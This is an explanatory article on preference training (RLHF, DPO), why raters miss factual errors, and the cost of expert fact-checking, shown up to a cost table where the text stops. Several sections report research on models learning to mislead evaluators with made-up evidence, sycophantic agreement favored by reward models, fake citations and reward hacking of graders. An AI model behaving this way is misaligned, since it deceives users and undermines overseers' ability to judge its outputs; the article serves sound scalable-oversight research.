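# Using human preference feedback to reduce factual errors: the cost of expert labels and the case for AI-assisted fact-checking

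## What is human preference feedback, and what is a factuality label?

Human preference feedback is training data for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. Developers use many thousands of these records to train the model to write more answers like the ones people chose. A factuality label records whether a statement in an answer is true, or whether a stated source supports it. The two judgments can conflict, because raters (the people who label model answers) often miss factual errors and may well prefer a polished answer that contains one. Anyone who wants a model to make fewer such errors has to decide which judgment to collect, and from whom.

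### From a preference label to a trained model

The standard way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which merely continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then came the part that uses preferences:

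1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one. That choice is the preference label.
3. The developers fit a reward model. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and they adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the original model towards answers that score well.

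The OpenAI raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Other projects let raters say how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight points. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, that developers commonly reduce those grades to which answer was better before they train the reward model.

Fitting it takes a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

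P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B to the same prompt, and P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked, and fitting the model means minimizing the average penalty.

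The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so no particular score means that an answer is correct. Lambert makes the same point about the labels, which mark the chosen answer as better than the alternative shown, though both may be wrong.

Step 4 needs a brake. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this penalty allows a shortcut. For any set of rewards, the penalised problem has an exact best solution, and the algebra also runs backwards. The reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the best model makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a term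 that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward scores, and the separate reward model disappears. The method, direct preference optimization or DPO, minimises this loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( β·log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β·log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

A is the answer the rater preferred, and B is the one the rater rejected. π(A) is the probability that the model being trained writes exactly answer A in reply to the prompt, and π₀(A) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. π(B) and π₀(B) are the corresponding probabilities for B, and log is the natural logarithm. The positive constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, with the strongest effect on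 pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book describes it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Text such as medical advice rarely has a reference answer, so a person or an AI model still has to judge it.

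### False, or only unsupported

The unit to judge is the claim, a short statement with one piece of information that a person can check separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) call this an atomic fact in *FACTSCORE*. A factual error is a false claim.

The word "hallucination" is used for two kinds of error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which conflict with real-world knowledge, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text in the prompt. Its example of a faithfulness error is a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the vaccine was approved in 2019.

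Even a fixed source can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses these distinctions to define two criteria. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the source. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the source or is untrue. An answer that adds a true detail from outside the source fails only the faithfulness criterion, so a dataset's error rate depends partly on which criterion its makers chose.

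Min and colleagues chose to label whether a source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, on the grounds that sources conflict and that truthfulness should depend on a source the reader trusts. They checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra* (1934). Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other, so the claim was labeled "Not-supported" based on that absence. In another case, a Wikipedia table listed one debut-director award for a film, while the running text spoke of various awards, and the AI system had repeated the running text. Support is easier to judge than truth because two people reading the same page can usually agree on what is in it, but the page's gaps and mistakes carry over into the label.

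### What the rater has to do

To give a preference label, a rater reads two answers and judges which is better overall. How much helpfulness, clarity, tone and accuracy each count depends on the instructions and the rater's own taste. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training labels, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They recorded hallucination in a yes/no field, separate from the overall quality score.

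A rater, or now often a program, produces a factuality label by splitting the answer into claims, searching for evidence on each one, and judging each claim against the evidence found. In Min and colleagues' data, biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words contained between 26 and 41 claims on average, depending on the system that wrote them. Labeling whole sentences would take less work but lose information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

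The answer options differ between projects. Min and colleagues' raters chose between Supported, Not-supported and Irrelevant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters label whole sentences as Inaccurate, Unsupported, Disputed or Accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. For scoring, the researchers merged Unsupported and Disputed into Inaccurate, so the final numbers don't distinguish false sentences from those for which raters found no evidence.

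Much of the work in factuality labelling is finding the evidence. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected both preferences and error labels from the same workers. Each task took about six minutes per question, but the preference task covered four answers and the error-marking task only one. The workers were given the relevant reference passages, so these times don't include searching for sources.

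### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks how much vitamin C an adult needs each day and whether food alone can supply it. These two answers are invented for illustration.

Answer A: "Adults need about 400 mg of vitamin C a day. Happily, there's no need for a supplement, because a normal varied diet provides all the vitamin C your body requires. Fresh strawberries are a particularly good source."

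Answer B: "40 mg a day for adults. Diet covers it. Strawberries are a good source."

According to a health page that Jain and colleagues reproduce in an example, adults aged 19 to 64 need 40 mg a day, which an ordinary diet should supply. Answer A is better written, but its dose is wrong by a factor of ten.

A rater who doesn't know the figure, and doesn't look it up, will probably prefer A. The preference label is then "A over B" and nothing more. It holds no reason for the choice and no trace of the dose. Claim-level labels for the same two answers look like this:

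| Claim | True? | What the health page shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: adults need about 400 mg a day | No | Contradicts it |
| A: a normal diet provides enough | Yes | Supports it |
| A: strawberries are a good source | Yes | Silent |
| B: adults need 40 mg a day | Yes | Supports it |
| B: diet provides enough | Yes | Supports it |
| B: strawberries are a good source | Yes | Silent |

If claims are labelled by whether they are true, A gets two out of three right and B gets all three. If they are labelled by whether the health page alone supports them, A scores one and B scores two, because the quoted passage doesn't mention strawberries. Checking the strawberry claim takes another search, and the sources give somewhat different figures. The same example from Jain and colleagues quotes a US food database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of raw strawberries and a scientific review that gives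 a usual range of 5 to 50 mg. Both figures support the claim, but a rater had to read two more pages to check it.

In RLHF, the preference label trains the reward model to score A higher and B lower. The reward model may learn to favor A's warm tone, length or full sentences, but it may also learn to favor the figure of 400 mg, because the label doesn't show which of these made A the preferred answer. DPO is even less selective. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so an update that makes A more likely raises the probability of every word of A in its place, including "400", and lowers that of B's "40". A single pair changes a large model very little, but thousands of pairs with the same slant can change it substantially.

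Claim-level labels can be used in training in two ways. One is to turn them back into preference pairs, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) do in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They compute a truthfulness score for each answer, such as the share of its claims that a reference text supports, then run DPO with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. (Their scores come from software, but human labels would also work.) In the vitamin example, B is now preferred, so the update favors B over A. But the update still applies to whole answers, so A's two true sentences become less likely along with the false one.

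Wu and colleagues instead keep the location of the error. They train a separate reward model for each type of error, and the one for facts gives a reward after every sentence. Their example question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. In the model's reply, the first sentence is false (water takes longer to boil there) and the second is true (it boils at a lower temperature). An ordinary preference reward gives the whole reply a single −0.35. The factuality reward is −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.5 for the second, and each sentence also earns +0.3 for relevance. Applied to answer A, this method would penalise the sentence with the dose and reward the other two, so the algorithm would have separate signals for what to change and what to keep. A weight on each reward model lets developers decide how much a factual error should matter relative to, say, missing information.

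### Gold labels and agreement

All of this assumes the factuality labels are right. To measure how accurate raters or AI checkers are, researchers compare their labels with a gold label, the one treated as correct. Jain and colleagues had three raters with special training in fact-checking judge each sentence, and used the majority verdict as the gold label. They reviewed some of these gold labels by hand and found them very accurate, but the labels are still human judgments, so a score of 90% means 90% agreement with the raters' majority verdict.

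Where no gold label exists, researchers often measure how well raters agree with each other. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label; for InstructGPT's preference labels it was about 73%. This figure can make labels look more reliable than they are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, also warn that when the thing to be found is rare, most of the agreement is about its absence. Two raters who mark nearly every claim as true will agree almost always, even if they never flag the same error. Chance-corrected statistics measure how far agreement exceeds what guessing would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters, while Krippendorff's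 alpha handles any number of raters and allows for missing labels. A high value still shows only consistency, as James (2026) stresses in *Counting on Consensus*, because raters can share a mistake. Disagreement also means different things for preference and factuality labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that comparisons between similar answers have no unambiguous right answer, so careful raters still differ. Whether adults need 400 mg of vitamin C a day does have a right answer, so if two raters disagree about it, one of them is wrong.

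Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes in its definition systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills involved. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF and DPO both depend on people judging answers accurately. An AI fact-checker that helps a rater catch the wrong dose is a small case of scalable oversight that researchers can already test.

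## Why do preference labels miss factual errors, and what does training on them do?

A careful rater can still prefer the warm answer with the wrong vitamin C dose, because raters are asked only which answer is better, and they can notice the tone at a glance but need a search to check the dose. Researchers can measure how often ratings miss such errors by collecting overall ratings and error labels for the same answers. Finding out what training on these ratings does to a model is harder, and the results of the best-known experiment on that question held up badly when another team reran part of it.

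### What a factual error costs an answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the texts and people wrote the rest. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, refusals, repetition and bad formatting, appeared in each text.

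The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the error marks and drops any predictor that adds too little. Six of the ten error types kept a weight, which estimates how many points a text loses when it has that error. The estimated loss was largest for refusing a reasonable request, and far smaller for factual errors and for statements that misreport the text in the prompt.

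A weight that low could mean that raters notice factual errors but don't much mind them, or that they don't notice them. Other results in the study point to the second explanation. Chance-corrected agreement among the error-markers was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors, the lowest for any error type. Factual errors are harder to spot because a false statement usually looks like a true one, whereas anyone can recognise a refusal by reading it. Unreliable error marks also weaken the regression. Random mistakes in a predictor pull its weight towards zero, so they may account for some of the low weight. But the people giving overall scores weren't looking for errors, so they are unlikely to have caught many that the error-markers missed.

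To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored the mismatched answer as less relevant than the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers, even though swapping an answer doesn't make it less true and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then let it guide their judgment of individual errors.

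Adding a box marked "contains false information" to a preference task may not produce a real factuality label. Unless the rater checks something, the tick may just reflect their overall impression of the response. Ouyang and colleagues used a box of this kind, a yes/no hallucination field, for InstructGPT. Marking errors can also affect the overall score. When raters had to mark errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked the errors more closely.

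### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment Hosking and colleagues varied the style on purpose. They put a hidden instruction in front of each prompt that told the model to sound authoritative, or cautious, or to use simple or complex language, and collected ratings for 1,500 new texts. Since a change of style might change how many errors a model really makes, the three authors also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts with a factual error:

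| Instructed style | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the authors found the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the authors' rate for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive texts.

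The authors' own figures are rough. Their 300 examples were spread over five styles, or about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The gap between the crowd's figures and the authors' is much too wide to be explained by the small sample or the shorter answers.

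These raters were instructed to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of texts, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time a rater had to read both texts and consider seven types of error in each. Nobody can look up many claims at that pace, so a confident tone becomes one of the few clues to whether a text is accurate.

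Assertive texts also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality. This correlation alone can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The hidden instructions help show the direction because they changed the style deliberately. Asking for assertiveness raised perceived quality slightly, and the cautious answers got the worst ratings.

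*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people spotted fewer errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human evaluators and leading reward models strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. Most of these are harmless decoration, but links, like citations, look like evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a deliberately naive preference model on pairs of answers, one from a model before post-training (the stage that includes preference training) and one from after it. The naive model preferred the post-trained answers almost entirely because they contained more citations, and the number of citations doesn't show whether the cited works exist.

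Raters would catch more errors if they had more time and a source to check against, but they would still miss some. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined a dataset in which annotators had checked summaries against their source articles for factual inconsistencies. A language model proposed possible errors, and human experts decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent, 128 contained a factual inconsistency.

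Ordinary preference data may contain few chances to learn about facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations in which users had chosen between model answers. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Typical mistakes were slightly wrong numbers and invented book titles by real authors. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, though these counts are too small to give a rate. One user who knew Italian comics well did catch an error, after testing the model until it made something up.

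### Telling people what they already believe

Raters can also prefer a false answer because it agrees with the user's mistaken belief. This is an example of sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 preference pairs from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or assertive, then used these features in a regression to predict the raters' choices.

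Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of an answer winning, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so any errors it missed would not have counted.

The same researchers then tested whether a reward model would score a true reply above one that agreed with the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply corrected the user in about a sentence, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third argued persuasively that the user was right. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions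 the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also showed the flattering reply and the explained correction to crowdworkers, five per pair, without internet access. These raters mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They were judging two well-written arguments on a subject they didn't know. A similar problem explains at least part of the 95% figure, because the bare correction gave the reward model little to score besides accuracy.

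This was a stress test in which the researchers told a model to agree with the user, then picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The effect looks milder in everyday preference data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement on three preference datasets. They computed how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare two anonymous models) and 1.5 in a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

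Much of that margin came from cases where the user was right and the response correctly agreed. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the five-country data. How much raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are and what the project asks of them, so a general taste for flattery does not explain most missed errors.

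Developers can't solve this just by deleting the flattering pairs, though. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned through DPO to give way to users. Only 11 examples in its training data (0.004%) had a user making a factual correction. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly across many ordinary-looking pairs.

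### Why more ratings don't cancel the mistakes

If raters' mistakes were random, a large dataset would average them out. Mistakes that lean towards the confident answer do not average out, and a small calculation shows why. Go back to the vitamin C answers, where A is warm and wrong and B is curt and right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of raters look up the dose and choose B. The other 70% go by impression and choose A four times out of five. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits that majority with

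r(A) − r(B) = log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

Ten times as many raters would pin down the 0.24 more precisely and leave the wrong answer ahead. If c is the share of raters who check, and q is the share of the rest who fall for the wrong answer, then the wrong answer wins whenever

(1 − c) · q > 1/2

With q at 0.8, more than 37.5% of raters would have to look up the dose before the majority changed sides.

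Training can then widen a narrow majority. The exact best solution of the penalised RLHF problem, the one that DPO exploits, multiplies the odds of A against B by

exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β )

with the same β as in the DPO loss. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 11. A model that began equally likely to write either answer would end up writing A about eleven times for every B. Among raters A had a 56% majority, and in the model's output its share against B would be 92%. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but the direction is the same.

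*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related argument about raters under sustained strain. A systematic shift in their preferences can enter the learned reward and change the odds of one response against another. The paper also points out that developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts held-out preference labels. If those labels come from the same population of raters, a reward model that has learned their shared bias will pass.

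### Looking correct and being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to catch this happening with real people. Their reasoning rests on three different rewards for the same answer:

- R*, true correctness. This is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.
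- R-human, the judgment of an ordinary rater in limited time. Raters overlook subtle errors and take shortcuts.
- R-train, the reward model's score. Training actually uses this one, because no project can put a person behind every training step.

Training increases R-train. If R-train reflects the raters' weaknesses, R-human may rise while R* stays the same. The answers then look better to the people checking them but are no more correct.

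The main test was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small open model from 2023, and ran RLHF on it twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

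Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had the passage and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

| Result | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in how often evaluators approved the answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
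| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in either run. The evaluators were not good at the task even before the model was trained, and after its task-specific training they did worse than random guessing. The wrong-answer figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

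Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run and 76% in the general one, so a few susceptible people do not explain the effect. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. In a parallel test, a model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two easiest checks. Ten students with programming experience approved 29.6% of its wrong programs before this training and 47.9% after.

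Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments from before and after training. Both versions made up evidence, but the starting model often did it badly, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, the model's wrong arguments stayed consistent and its made-up evidence was more relevant. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quoted figures on national research spending. The evaluator accepted the argument because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

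For comparison, the researchers also trained the model directly on R*, which rewarded it only when its answer was correct. Evaluators judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved grew much less than with the learned rewards. The explanations stayed unconvincing because R* did not reward them, and evaluators often chose "not sure".

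### A rerun with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this work and found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They first reproduced the training result, in which the reward went up and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they checked the input the models had been given.

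The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before passing it to the model. The team checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough to settle the question, so the model mostly had to guess. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could score only how good the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward run with the full story for both. The longer text required a newer model, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the story again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or the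 prompts as well as on the missing text.

The team reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They criticize the programming test more mildly. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that training with the problem fixed. They still regard the risk as real, but dispute the claim that it appeared under standard training conditions.

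According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the gaps were part of the design, since real raters don't have time to read everything either. But the original paper never mentions the gaps and presents its pipeline as ordinary RLHF, so readers couldn't know that the model usually couldn't have found the right answer.

If the comparison run on true correctness used the same shortened stories, the model must have improved either on the minority of questions it could still answer or by using clues in the answer options. Neither would be much evidence that it had learned to be accurate.

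The results support a narrower claim than the title suggests. The evaluators did make mistakes, and a model trained by a judge that could not see the evidence did produce wrong answers that people found more convincing. The rerun indicates that this need not happen when the model and the judge both have the evidence, at least on these questions. Because the team restored the story to both at once, the rerun cannot show whose access mattered more.

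The flawed version is still informative about factual errors. A reward model that is never given the story is much like a rater who judges the vitamin C answers without looking up the dose. But the models being trained differ. A chatbot's training data often includes the correct figure, so the chatbot could give it, whereas the Llama model had no access to what happened in the missing pages. Training on preferences may do less harm when the model has access to the truth and the truth also makes a good answer.

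### What carries over to fact-checking

These results come from older models, and the training experiments used small ones. Larger current models make fewer crude mistakes, so the errors left for raters to catch are subtler. They also write fluently from the start, so training may have less persuasiveness left to add. Repeating the human half of the experiment with a current model and a sound pipeline would settle whether these results still hold, but nobody has done so.

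The three-minute limit also matters. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators were skimming. They would surely have done better with unlimited time, but commercial raters have time limits too.

Unlike in this task, a rater who is fact-checking isn't given a passage. Sometimes that makes the job easier, because the rater can look up the daily dose of vitamin C in half a minute. But to check a claim about a drug interaction, the rater has to find the right source, understand it and notice if another source disagrees. A domain expert is more likely to manage that, although experts sometimes disagree.

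Newer experiments with automatic graders show mixed results when training rewards mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models checked the grader. Of the criteria the grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

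*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found much less harm in programming. Its tests let some wrong programs through, and in 12% to 14% of training batches with any passing program, every program that passed was wrong. Training with these leaky tests earned 8.4 points more reward, but performance on separate problems differed by only 0.2 points. The researchers describe the errors as "selected, not taught" because the model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training.

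The contrast may arise because programs that wrongly pass a test have little in common, so there is no general trick for a model to learn, whereas an authoritative tone can persuade a judge on many different medical questions. If so, relying on a judge who doesn't check the facts is riskier for prose answers to factual questions than for many other tasks.

Deployed products also provide some evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgments. A user's thumbs-up shows only that the answer pleased them, whereas a paid annotator can at least follow an instruction to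 look something up, if the project pays for the time.

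## What does it cost to have experts check facts?

The cost of paying people to look things up is the product of five numbers:

cost = answers × claims per answer × hours per claim × hourly pay × raters per claim

Take a developer who wants factuality labels for 10,000 medical answers. The project is invented, but the time and pay figures come from real studies. Each answer contains 30 claims. A doctor needs six minutes (0.1 hours) per claim and earns $130 an hour, and only one doctor judges each claim:

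10,000 × 30 × 0.1 × $130 × 1 = $3.9 million

That pays for 300,000 judgments and 30,000 hours of work.

Preference labels for 10,000 pairs of answers cost far less, at $10,000 for 500 hours of work, assuming pay of $20 an hour and three minutes per pair, roughly the pace of the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The factuality labels cost 390 times as much because there are 30 times as many judgments, each takes twice as long, and the hourly pay is 6.5 times as high. Doctors' pay is only part of the problem, since the same checks would still cost $600,000 if people paid $20 an hour could do them at the same speed.

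The gap can be even wider, because a developer turning truthfulness scores into preference pairs, as Tian and colleagues do, would have to check both answers in each pair. That would raise the doctors' bill to $7.8 million.

### From ten seconds to six minutes

After project size, the time per claim varies more between projects than any other number in the formula. Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check machine-written biographies. The $4 cost per biography paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, so each claim took between 14 and 37 seconds.

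The work went quickly because one Wikipedia page covers most of what a short biography says. After reading the page once, a rater can check many claims at a glance. The freelancers also started from a list of claims that InstructGPT had drafted, and they could discard irrelevant ones without checking them.

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) report an even faster pace of about 350 claims an hour, or ten seconds each, for *MUCH*, a dataset for testing methods that spot likely errors in chatbot answers. The speed makes sense given what the raters had to do.

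The researchers told the chatbots to be very concise, so the answers averaged under 100 characters. A program then cut each answer into pieces, starting a new "claim" at each punctuation mark or common word such as "the" or "was". The claims averaged about five tokens, so many were sentence fragments.

The raters rarely had to search for evidence either. Each question could be answered from a single, known Wikipedia page. The instructions included that page's summary box and the three passages most relevant to the question, each about 120 tokens long. Raters could open other Wikipedia pages, and sometimes had to when a chatbot gave an unexpected answer that might still be true.

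The labelling rules also saved time. If an answer said that the first Carolingian king was Clovis, the rater marked only "Clovis" as incorrect. If the answer then gave Clovis's date of birth, the rater marked that as incorrect too, without looking it up. The figure of 350 claims an hour therefore reflects how fast people can compare a few words with a passage in front of them, and is a poor guide to how fast they can fact-check an ordinary chatbot answer.

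Doctors took about 35 times as long per claim in a study by Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* The researchers asked AI systems questions that had already been answered by Cochrane reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question, weigh their quality and draw a conclusion. Two doctors then compared claims from the AI answers with the reviews and judged whether the answers covered the reviews' conclusions. They reported an average of six minutes per claim.

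The doctors had the source in front of them too, but it was much harder to use than a Wikipedia summary box. AI systems often got the direction of a treatment's effect backwards, overstated how certain the evidence was, or applied a narrow finding too broadly. To catch these errors, a doctor has to understand what the review found, for whom, and how confident its authors were.

The six-minute figure also excludes the time spent searching for a source. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical students and AI researchers to find at least one trustworthy web page for each chatbot answer about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. They could skip an answer on an unfamiliar subject if they found nothing reasonable after about ten minutes of searching.

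Six minutes is more than an expert needs to check the daily dose of vitamin C, and may be too little for a disputed drug interaction. The $3.9 million cost is proportional to the average time per claim, so if that average were two minutes, the cost would fall to $1.3 million.

### What an hour costs

Cecil and Freedman hired two kinds of reviewer through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. The 21 general practitioners earned $130 an hour. The other 156 reviewers had passed Prolific's fact-checking test, and their suggested rate was $30 an hour. Students and medical professionals on the researchers' own staff did part of the first round of labelling and earned more than $18 an hour.

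The two groups from Prolific did different jobs. The $30 fact-checkers had to find evidence and explain how it bore on the text. The doctors relied on what they already knew and on earlier reviewers' comments, and in 12% of their judgments they said the passage needed more research. The worked example therefore combines a doctor's pay from one study with the time doctors took in another, where they read a source closely. That seems a fair guess at what careful medical checking would cost, but no single project paid exactly that.

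Advertised pay varies even more. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put pay for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents at between $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform and $300 on the highest. At those rates, the 30,000 hours would cost between $720,000 and $9 million. For AI training work of all kinds, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. These figures come from advertisements collected by a job board, so they may not match what people earn, but they suggest that $20 an hour is now on the low side for preference labels. At $50 an hour, the 10,000 comparisons would cost $25,000.

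Labeling costs rise in proportion to the number of raters per claim. Min and colleagues kept that number close to one by giving only 10% of their data to a second freelancer. Jung and colleagues had two doctors label every claim in their gold set and a third settle disagreements. The first two disagreed on about 31% of the claims they checked against the reviews, so claims checked this way needed an average of 2.3 doctors each.

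The table applies these different paces and pay rates to the same invented project of 10,000 answers and 300,000 claims.

| Who does the checking | Time per claim | Pay per hour | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters with short fragments and passages supplied | 10 seconds | $20 (assumed) | $17,000 |
| Freelancers checking biographies against Wikipedia | 14–37 seconds | $15–25 | $40,000 |
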